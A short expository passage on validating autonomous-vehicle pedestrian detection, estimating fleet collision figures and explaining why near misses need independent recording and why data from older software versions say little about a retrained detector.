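A large fleet would reveal the failure interval quickly, but by hitting pedestrians. If 10,000 cars each drive 1,000 hours a year, the figures used above give 140 encounters with pedestrians inside the interval, 70 collisions and 14 severe or fatal injuries a year. To find the failure earlier, the developer has to record near misses. A car that never detected the pedestrian won't register a near miss, so another sensor or a driver who brakes has to supply that information.

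Field data also reflect the software that was running at the time. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour enough that earlier experience is no longer representative. The old version's accident-free hours are therefore weak evidence that a retrained detector is safe, because the new detector may have a new failure interval.
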